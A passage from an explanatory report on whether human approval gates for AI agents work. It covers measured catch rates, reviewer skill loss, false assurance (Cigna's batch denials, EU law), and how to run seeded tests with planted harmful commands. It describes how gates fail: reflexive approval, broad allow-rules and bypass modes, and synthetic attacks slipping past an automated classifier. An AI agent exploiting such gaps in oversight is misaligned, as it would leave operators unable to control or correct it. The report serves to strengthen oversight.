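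Those five tasks come closest to an approval gate. People overseeing the agent avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time and a confusingly worded question 82% of the time, compared with 33% and 46% for people working alone. But they avoided an unnecessary registration only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people working alone. Each figure comes from only about a dozen people. Tang and colleagues also observed that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, but the agent rarely asked, and it did so at moments that obviously mattered, such as before placing an order.

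People also looked at less when they oversaw the agent. They noticed fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, and some looked only at the product the agent had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. A reviewer in this position can judge whether the proposed action is acceptable but may not realise there was a better one.

Medicine has larger trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, software that flags possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

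These trials show what an AI adds to a doctor, but a gate depends on what a person adds to an AI, which can be very different. Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The doctors mostly didn't benefit from access to better answers than their own. A reviewer who made the same mistake at a gate would reject correct answers.

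The experiments with AI agents can be put side by side, together with Yan's experiment on permission rules from the previous section.

| Study | What the reviewer had to catch | How common it was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code that passed its tests | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
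| Yan, for people who approved every action | Actions beyond what the task needed | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Tang and colleagues, when the agent asked | A manipulative web page | One per task | 25% to 82% |

Reviewers did best where they made few decisions and problems were common. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that rarity caused the low rate in Anthropic's experiment. But harmful actions in everyday use are probably much rarer than in the last three studies, so a designer with no data of their own should start near the top of the table. The choice of rate greatly changes the result. If reviewers catch 39% of harmful actions, the gate breaks even when it leads people to propose 65% more of them. At the testers' rate, it breaks even at 16% more.

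### Skill loss and the manual fallback

The catch rate can also fall over months or years, as reviewers forget how to do the work they are reviewing. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. People are expected to step in when something goes wrong, but the machine has taken over the routine work that kept them skilled enough to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the idea to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

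*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from people who use AI to help with their work, not from people who only approve what it does. It responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while people overseeing an agent must follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise the steps. It adds that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This argument may be right, but it is a prediction rather than a measurement.

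The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where researchers can compare doctors' work without AI before and after they get used to it. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. But the study had no comparison group that never used AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

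*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
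| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant before-and-after difference in either group. But their results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Each doctor did between 69 and 312 examinations with the AI, which may be too few for a skill to fade.

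Skill loss is therefore possible but not established, even in the field with the best data. Approving an agent's actions may well be worse for skill than using AI in colonoscopy. The doctors in these studies still did every examination themselves, whereas a programmer who only approves commands no longer writes them.

If reviewers do lose skill, the fallback gets worse along with the gate. In the earlier example, the failed gate let through 10 harmful commands a month, 6 more than the number of mistakes the team made when it worked by hand. Suppose that after two years of approving commands, the same team would make 8 mistakes a month by hand instead of 4. The failed gate still lets through 10 harmful commands, but that is now only 2 more than manual work, because the team has become worse at manual work. Anyone who uses manual work as the baseline should therefore measure how well the staff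 do it now, since records from before the agent arrived may overstate their current skill.

A reviewer who no longer understands the database well enough to spot a dangerous command is often the person who would have to run the database by hand if the company switched the agent off. A company that treats manual work as its backup for a failed gate may therefore have lost both, because both depend on that reviewer's understanding of the database.

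*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. This uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and won't by itself show whether people still have the skill. A team that did 20 of its 1,000 monthly commands by hand would, at its old rate of 4 mistakes per 1,000, make about one harmful mistake a year, far too few to reveal a decline. To detect one, the company would have to set harder exercises, such as restoring a damaged copy of the database without the agent, and see how long the team takes and what it gets wrong.

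## False assurance for managers, regulators and the public

A company can truthfully tell its board, its regulator and its customers that a person approves every database command, even when that person can no longer judge the commands. *False assurance* is the confidence that others place in a gate because it exists, regardless of what it catches. Unlike relaxation, which changes what reaches the gate, false assurance changes the decisions of people who never see a prompt, including whether to use the agent at all.

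### From "a human approves" to a weaker check

In the earlier example of 1,000 commands a month, the unreviewed agent brings in $9,900. If each of its 10 harmful commands costs $1,500, it also does $15,000 of damage, so a manager who knows this leaves it switched off.

Now suppose someone adds a gate, and the manager hears that a person approves every command. The manager guesses that the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones. That would cut the damage to $3,000 and earn the company $6,900 a month, so the manager turns the agent on. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the damage is $12,960 and the company loses $3,060 a month.

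The whole loss in this example comes from the decision to deploy, since nobody has become careless and the reviewer is better than nothing. The agent is worth running only if the catch rate is above 1 − B/D, where B is the monthly benefit and D is the larger monthly damage without review. Here that threshold is 34%. The company loses money if the manager deploys the agent believing the catch rate is above 34% when it is actually below. If the manager would have run the agent anyway, the mistaken belief causes no loss at this step.

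The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may neglect thorough testing because they assume human checks will catch any defects. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments. The providers relied on oncologists to notice its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

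A regulator or legislator who accepts a human reviewer as a safeguard has less reason to ask how often the system is wrong. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as "quickly becoming the default answer" in US policy on government AI. Organisations may also conclude that a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice, and so skip the precautions they would take with an automated one. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating by itself when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations.

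The people affected by a decision are the last check on it, but they may assume that someone has looked at their case and see little point in objecting. Managers can then mistake the lack of complaints for evidence that the decisions are sound.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

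Green argues that the evidence is against this assumption. People defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and struggle to tell the two apart. The policies therefore don't provide the promised protection, and they also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its recommendations, and the vendor can blame the same official when something goes wrong.

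Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court reasoned in part that judges remained free to disagree with the score, but that freedom protects a defendant only if judges can recognise a bad score.

Green wants institutions to take over the main burden of oversight from individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. Green doesn't recommend removing the reviewers without making these other changes, since that would leave the same flawed algorithms running with even less to restrain them.

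One reply is that bad review should be improved. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, agree that a person who merely approves a predetermined result gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". But they think human reviewers can provide effective control in a well-designed system, if its designers intend this from the start and can make a substantive argument that the system achieves it. The experiments on reviewers partly support this view, since people caught far more in some settings than in others.

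This reply is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, and it mainly weakens any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Public approval is easier to dispute because it takes time, a legislature may approve proposals with as little scrutiny as a tired reviewer, and a majority can approve a tool that treats a minority badly. It also suits a city buying a risk score better than a company that changes its agent every month. But the company could still adopt the other half of the proposal and not count a reviewer as a safeguard until somebody has shown what the reviewer catches.

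### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

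The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The fit is only partial because an attentive driver would have had time to respond. A reviewer who has to judge hundreds of commands a day using only a misleading summary would fit the description better.

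Blaming the reviewer also prolongs false assurance. If a company decides that one careless person caused the accident, it can replace that person and keep telling everyone that a human approves each action. The EDPS recommends investigating the conditions of the work instead. For example, when a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures didn't help.

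Reviewers may not feel responsible even when everyone else thinks they are. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each, the drone ran into trouble and the screen showed six possible actions. A simulated AI left all six available to one group and greyed out the unsafe ones for the others, leaving four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

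Participants with one option could only accept or reject it, much like a reviewer at an approval gate. They felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and thought they knew less about the situation and had less influence on the outcome. The other three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. Participants with one option rejected it in only 22 of roughly 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it couldn't rescue the drone.

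The responsibility they gave up didn't clearly pass to anybody else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in every group. The paper's abstract says the same about ratings of the AI's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

The participants had no expertise with drones, faced no real consequences, and reported their own feelings. Still, a company could easily hold a reviewer fully responsible for a decision that the reviewer feels the software made. Offering a real alternative might help, such as running the command on a copy of the database first. Adding a useless second option would not, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". There is also a trade-off, because the group with one option made the most accurate decisions. The simulated AI was always right about which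 actions were unsafe, so leaving people only one option improved their accuracy.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna is one of the largest US health insurers. Here the proposed action is refusing to pay a claim, and the reviewer is a *medical director*, a doctor Cigna employs to judge claims. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer can refuse a claim on medical grounds.

More than a decade ago, Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular diagnoses. In a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), software picks out claims that don't match the list and sends them to medical directors, who sign the refusals. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two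 months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing in batches, saying "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many small claims without review because reviewing them cost more than paying them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, estimated that this would save about $2.4 million a year by refusing more than 17,800 claims it had previously covered, and went ahead. Without the gate, then, Cigna would have paid such claims. If the doctors' review was as thin as the documents suggest, their signatures let Cigna refuse them in states where it could not lawfully have done so without a doctor.

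That doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. Nobody has published the share of wrong refusals that the medical directors caught.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. The wording of the letter made him suspect that the doctor who signed it had taken little care. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. He then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 refusals would stand without anyone reviewing them again.

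Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed jointly with patients who are suing it, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* (Hilton) quotes an earlier company statement that called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx.

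The patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim, for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna, they couldn't point to anything in their health plans that required the company to cover their claims or prohibited a system like PxDx. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted that three of the six named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Claims that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and competed unfairly under California law went forward.

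Whether the doctors' review was adequate is still in dispute. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, both sides proposed new deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients would ask to represent a wider class by October 29, 2026, and Cigna would respond by January 11, 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

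### What EU law requires of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, with duties for both the companies that make them and those that use them. These systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, but not normally coding agents.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

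These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Under the amendment that the European Parliament and EU governments agreed in 2026, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Companies should check the current text before relying on these dates.

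A reviewer with no training or no power to refuse would not meet Article 26. Reviewers can also lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. The EDPS describes a program that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this.

It is less clear whether a trained reviewer with full authority, who approves everything by reflex, would satisfy the Act. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, and much of Article 14 concerns what the system lets the overseer do. A company could argue that it had met every listed condition, and a regulator could reply that nobody was *effectively* overseeing the system. The regulator's reading seems closer to the Act's purpose, but courts haven't settled the question because the duties don't apply yet. Manheim and Homewood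 criticise the Act for assuming without evidence that oversight works and for not clearly defining what it requires.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators don't let a company avoid this rule with a token review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A nominal reviewer is therefore a weak defence under the GDPR, at least for decisions about people. Neither law would normally govern a programmer who approves `npm test` by reflex.

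### What a formal gate preserves

Even a gate that catches nothing can give people a right they would otherwise lack, because they can enforce the promise of review. The claims against Cigna went forward because the company's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). If Cigna had openly promised only a software check, the patients would have had a weaker case.

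Keeping a formal gate also makes real review easier to restore, because the software already pauses before each action and somebody already has the authority to say no. The company can train that person, give them more time or send them fewer requests without redesigning the whole process. A gate that has been removed could be hard to bring back, given the commercial pressure that Schulman expected against anything that slows an AI system down.

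These benefits are real, but the legal one comes late. The Cigna patients sued in 2023 and won't get a trial before the end of 2027. Their case also draws on reporting based on internal documents that an ordinary patient would never see, and someone who believes the review is real has no reason to sue to enforce the promise of one.

These benefits also don't depend on telling anyone that the gate currently works. A company can keep the pause, the power to refuse and the legal duty to review, and still remove much of the false assurance by admitting that its reviewer catches very little.

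### Wording an honest safety claim

"A human approves every action" describes a procedure, but people take it as a claim about safety. An honest claim should include the catch rate, the date of the test and how many requests the reviewer had to handle. It should also specify the kind of harm, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another.

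With Anthropic's results, the claim might read: "In a test published in August 2026, paid testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts." The manager in the earlier example, who needed a catch rate above 34%, would have left the agent switched off after reading this.

Publishing such figures is one of the proposals that the EDPS takes from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who designs institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Organisations would disclose whether their human oversight is genuine or symbolic, how it works, and how it performed in empirical tests. A company that has never tested its gate can honestly say only that a person approves each action and that nobody knows how many harmful ones they catch.

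The company should also withdraw its claimed catch rate when conditions change, until it has tested the gate again. A rate measured at 20 requests a day doesn't support a claim about a reviewer who now handles 200, and a new model may make kinds of mistakes that the old test never included.

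## Testing whether a gate still works

A company that wants to state its reviewer's catch rate has to measure it. Most gates already produce an approval rate, but the company can learn very little from it about what the reviewer catches.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

A perfect reviewer approves 99% of the earlier 1,000 commands and one who catches nothing approves 100%, so their approval rates differ by only one percentage point. Ordinary disagreement can easily change the rate by more than that, because people also reject harmless commands when they change their minds or want the work done another way.

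Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer then rejects this share of all requests:

r = p × c + (1 − p) × f.

The log shows r, but not p, c or f. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so r is 3%. If 1% of requests are harmful, then every 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones, and the 30 rejections could include all of them or none. A reviewer who catches every harmful request can have the same approval rate as one who catches none, so we can't tell from the approval rate whether users are clicking through by reflex.

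The rejection rate is more informative when harmful requests are common. The catch rate can't exceed r/p, the rejection rate divided by the share of requests that are harmful. If 10% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who rejected 3% of all requests would catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026), which covers exam questions written by AI, suggests extra training for reviewers who pass every item. That makes sense if flawed questions are common. But if 1% of requests are harmful, a batch of 100 contains no harmful requests 37% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would approve every request in such a batch.

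### Other signals, and how they mislead

Besides the approval rate, the gate's logs can show how long reviewers take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether reviewers get faster while approving just as often, and whether they take longer over complicated requests. Someone who spends two seconds each on `ls` and a dense ten-line script probably isn't reading the script.

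Fast decisions can also come from experience, and Jarmak writes that "speed is not negligence." A request's length doesn't show how much there is to check, because a command as short as `npm test` can run a long script. Slow decisions don't prove good review either. Most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment did extra checks but still missed most of the hidden defects.

Rejections are more useful when the company counts them separately for each type of request. If it believes that about 10% of proposed database deletions are harmful, and the reviewer rejects 1% of deletions, the reviewer catches at most about 10% of the harmful ones. But a high rejection rate, like the 39% for Claude's plans, may only reflect differences of taste. A falling rate may mean that the reviewer has become less attentive or that the agent has improved.

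Another thing to measure is how much never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic reported these figures for Claude Code as of June 2026:

| Way of skipping prompts | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule that allows some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Having used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Starting with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

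The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing a program such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had opened the gate almost completely, and in the second, about half had.

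A count of rules can also mislead. A narrow rule for a harmless command may help the reviewer by removing prompts that aren't worth reading, and bypass mode is reasonable in an isolated environment. The figures also predate the August switch to auto mode, in which Claude Code sets aside rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code.

Skipped prompts often turn up when things go wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that told the user too little contributed to 31. Public reports aren't a random sample, and a reflexive approval is harder to recognise afterwards than a disabled prompt. Still, a company should measure the catch rate over everything the agent does. If half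 of the harmful commands skip the prompt and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the rest, the gate catches only 6.8% of all harmful commands.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, because people start to aim at a measure once it matters to them, for instance by waiting before they click.

### Running a seeded test

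Planting known harmful items in the queue tests a reviewer much faster than waiting for real ones. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer would have to handle about 3,000 to see 30 harmful ones, and someone else would have to recheck all 3,000 to identify them. A smaller natural sample is nearly useless for measuring the catch rate. In Jarmak's example, 100 items include only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points.

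Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was a seeded test, with one planted command per person. AI companies have also let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted failures, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the companies' own reviewers, who check what the monitors flag. They want companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

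Before testing the reviewer's attention, the company should check that a rejection stops the action. Jarmak recommends testing this in a contained environment by disabling each component the gate depends on, then trying approvals, rejections, timeouts and expired approvals. A rejected action must fail whichever route it takes, and an action that changes after approval should go back to the reviewer.

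The test of the reviewer can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose realistic items, such as commands from past incidents and near misses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend having people judge historical cases with ample time, then comparing those verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. Add some harmless requests that look alarming, so that nobody can score well by rejecting everything unusual.
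2. Make the items harmless to execute, for instance by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. If the reviewer rejects a planted item, show them the real request afterwards, and don't pass the rejection to the agent, which never proposed that command.
3. Hide the timing. Place the items at random points, including late in long sessions, and make them look like any other request.
4. Score the answers. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends recording decision time and workload along with correct rejections. The reviewer's reason also matters, since someone may reject a dangerous command because of a spelling mistake.
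5. Tell the reviewer the result promptly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a missed item could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

The company should leave planted items out of its incident counts and out of any data it uses to train the agent. Otherwise, the agent might learn from approvals of commands that reviewers were meant to reject.

### What airports have learned

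Airport screeners, like reviewers at an approval gate, rarely see a real threat. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the pictures are meant to improve detection and identify weak screeners, and that many countries require them.

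*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responds when screeners do poorly on tests. A screener who finds less than a target percentage of projected images in a month may need remedial training (the percentage is secret). The TSA also runs live tests in which someone tries to smuggle a threat item through the checkpoint. A screener who misses it must stop doing that job immediately and retrain before returning.

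GAO found that some airports hadn't reported their test results between 2009 and 2014, although TSA policy required it, and that officials didn't systematically look for national trends. It attributed the missing reports to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. The TSA judged the pass rates from another testing programme, which used role players, to be unreliable. A testing programme can therefore also fail unnoticed, so someone should check that results are still arriving and being read.

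Projected images also test only one part of the checkpoint. They can't reveal a careless search or a badly run scanner, which an undercover inspector can exploit. Good Morning America recalled a 2015 ABC News report that undercover teams got weapons or explosive materials past screening 95% of the time. Lawmakers still called the results poor in 2017, though a source said they had improved. The equivalent of an undercover test for an approval gate is to let outsiders try to get a harmful action through by any route, including saved rules and bypass modes.

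### How many items to plant

A reviewer with catch rate c misses n independent items in a row with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. If a reviewer misses all 30 planted items, setting (1 − c)³⁰ equal to 0.05 gives c ≈ 0.095, so the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the catch rate is below about 10%. This limit is approximately 3/n.

| Planted items, all missed | 95% upper limit on the catch rate | Chance of this result if c is 5% | Chance of this result if c is 20% |
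|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

Thirty misses can be enough to conclude that a gate is worse than letting the agent act unreviewed. A catch rate of 9.5% offsets an increase of at most about 10.5% in the number of harmful actions proposed, so the company can draw this conclusion if it believes that the gate has led people to propose 20% more of them.

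Usually the reviewer catches a few items, and the company has to decide whether that is enough. Suppose it wants to distinguish a catch rate of 20% from one of 5%. With 27 planted items and a pass mark of four catches, a reviewer who catches 5% of items passes about 4% of the time, but one who catches 20% fails about 18% of the time. With 50 items and a pass mark of six, both error rates fall below 5%. Comparing two periods takes more items because the company has to estimate the catch rate in each. It needs about 75 per period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 5%.

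These calculations assume that each item is an independent trial. Thirty versions of the same dangerous command mostly test whether the reviewer knows that command. Testing 30 reviewers on one item each gives an estimate of their average performance, but hardly any information about a particular reviewer.

### How often to test

Safety engineers have the same problem with equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a shutdown valve. If the valve seizes, nobody notices until someone tests it or needs it. Engineers therefore calculate what share of the time the valve is likely to be broken, given how often it fails and how often they test it.

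Suppose a gate fails unnoticed about once a year, and the company tests it every three months. The failure is about equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so on average the gate stays broken for a month and a half before the next test. With one such failure a year, the gate is broken about 12.5% of the time. In general, with λ failures a year and T years between tests, the fraction of time it is broken is roughly λT/2.

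The exact figure is slightly lower, because a dead gate can't die again. If failures strike at a constant rate, the chance that the gate is dead at time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to T gives

1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

With an average of one failure a year (λ = 1) and a test every three months (T = 0.25), the gate would be dead 11.5% of the time. Testing once a year would raise that to 37%, and testing monthly would cut it to 4%.

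The formula assumes that every test finds the fault and that the company repairs it at once. If each test finds only half the faults, a gate on the three-month schedule is dead about 28% of the time. If tests find every fault but each repair takes a month, it is dead about 18% of the time.

Repairs can take far longer than that. According to Defense Daily, TSA inspectors submitted nine security vulnerabilities found in covert tests for correction from 2015 onwards, and the TSA's process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) recommended that the TSA set time frames for dealing with them. A company should likewise decide before a test who will act on a failure, by when, and what the AI agent may do in the meantime.

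One planted command every three months wouldn't satisfy the assumption about finding faults, because even a reviewer who catches 20% of planted commands would miss it four times out of five. Each test therefore has to use a batch of commands. A reviewer whose catch rate has fallen to 5% fails the 27-item test about 96% of the time, which is close to the ideal. But a reviewer who still catches 20% has a 55% chance of failing at least one of the four tests in a year. The 50-item version reduces that chance to about 18%.

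The formula suits faults that last until somebody repairs them, such as a missing program, an over-broad rule or a settled habit of approving everything, but not fatigue that builds up during the day and disappears overnight. Fatigue of that kind calls for shorter sessions. Software faults are also much easier to test for, because a script can submit a harmless request every night, leave it unanswered and confirm that it doesn't run. If a software fault occurs once a year and this check can detect it, nightly testing cuts the dead time to about 0.1%.

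### Objections to seeded tests

Reviewers may learn to spot the planted items. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible scenarios. GAO told the TSA to examine what affects the secrecy of its covert tests, according to HSToday. Pistillo and colleagues accept that seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. This makes a low score more trustworthy than a high one. The company can check whether reviewers are spotting the planted requests by asking them afterwards which ones they thought were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the company should treat the measured catch rate as too high.

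Planted items might also make people more attentive, even if nobody recognises them. Adding 30 harmful items to 3,000 requests, of which 30 were already harmful, doubles the number of harmful items a careful reviewer can find. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewing financial drafts checked more when it was told the error rate was higher. Human reviewers may respond differently, but airports project threat images partly in the hope of making screeners more attentive. If planting items does have this effect, the measured catch rate applies only while the company keeps planting them.

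Planted items add little work at a busy gate, where 30 of them add 1% to a load of 3,000 requests. They add proportionally more when requests are rare. A manager who approves 30 large payments a quarter would have nearly twice as many to review if 27 planted ones were added, so the company would have to pool results from several managers or accept a less certain answer. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting each reviewer's load, and planted items should count towards that limit.

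The most serious objection is that planted items test only for harms that somebody has already thought of. Outsiders can help. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Claude Code's automated classifier. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

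A company could do the same with people by training them on one set of planted commands and testing them on another that an outsider wrote. If they improve only on the first set, they have learned to recognize those commands but are no better at judging new ones. The outsider's set contains only attacks the outsider could imagine, so a good score on it is weak evidence that they would catch a kind of harm nobody has seen yet.

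## Whether audit trails make up for the costs

Even a good test finds a failed gate only after the gate has let some harmful actions through. A company might accept this because it keeps an *audit trail*, a lasting record of what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw and decided, and what the agent then did. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a way to protect such records but says that the method "does not prevent these events", which include unclear approvals and actions that differ from the approved ones. An audit trail therefore has to make up for the gate's costs afterwards, by limiting the damage or by changing how people behave.

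### What a useful trail records

| Part of the trail | What to record | What people can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The exact action, the agent's version and the user's instruction | Whether the fault lay in the instruction or in the agent's response |
| What the reviewer saw | The text and files on the screen | Whether the reviewer could have spotted the problem |
| Decision | Who decided, when the request appeared, when they answered, and any saved rule that answered for them | Whether a person approved the action at all |
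| Executed action | The action that ran, in full | Whether it matched the approved one |
| Outcome | What changed, and how to reverse it | What to repair |

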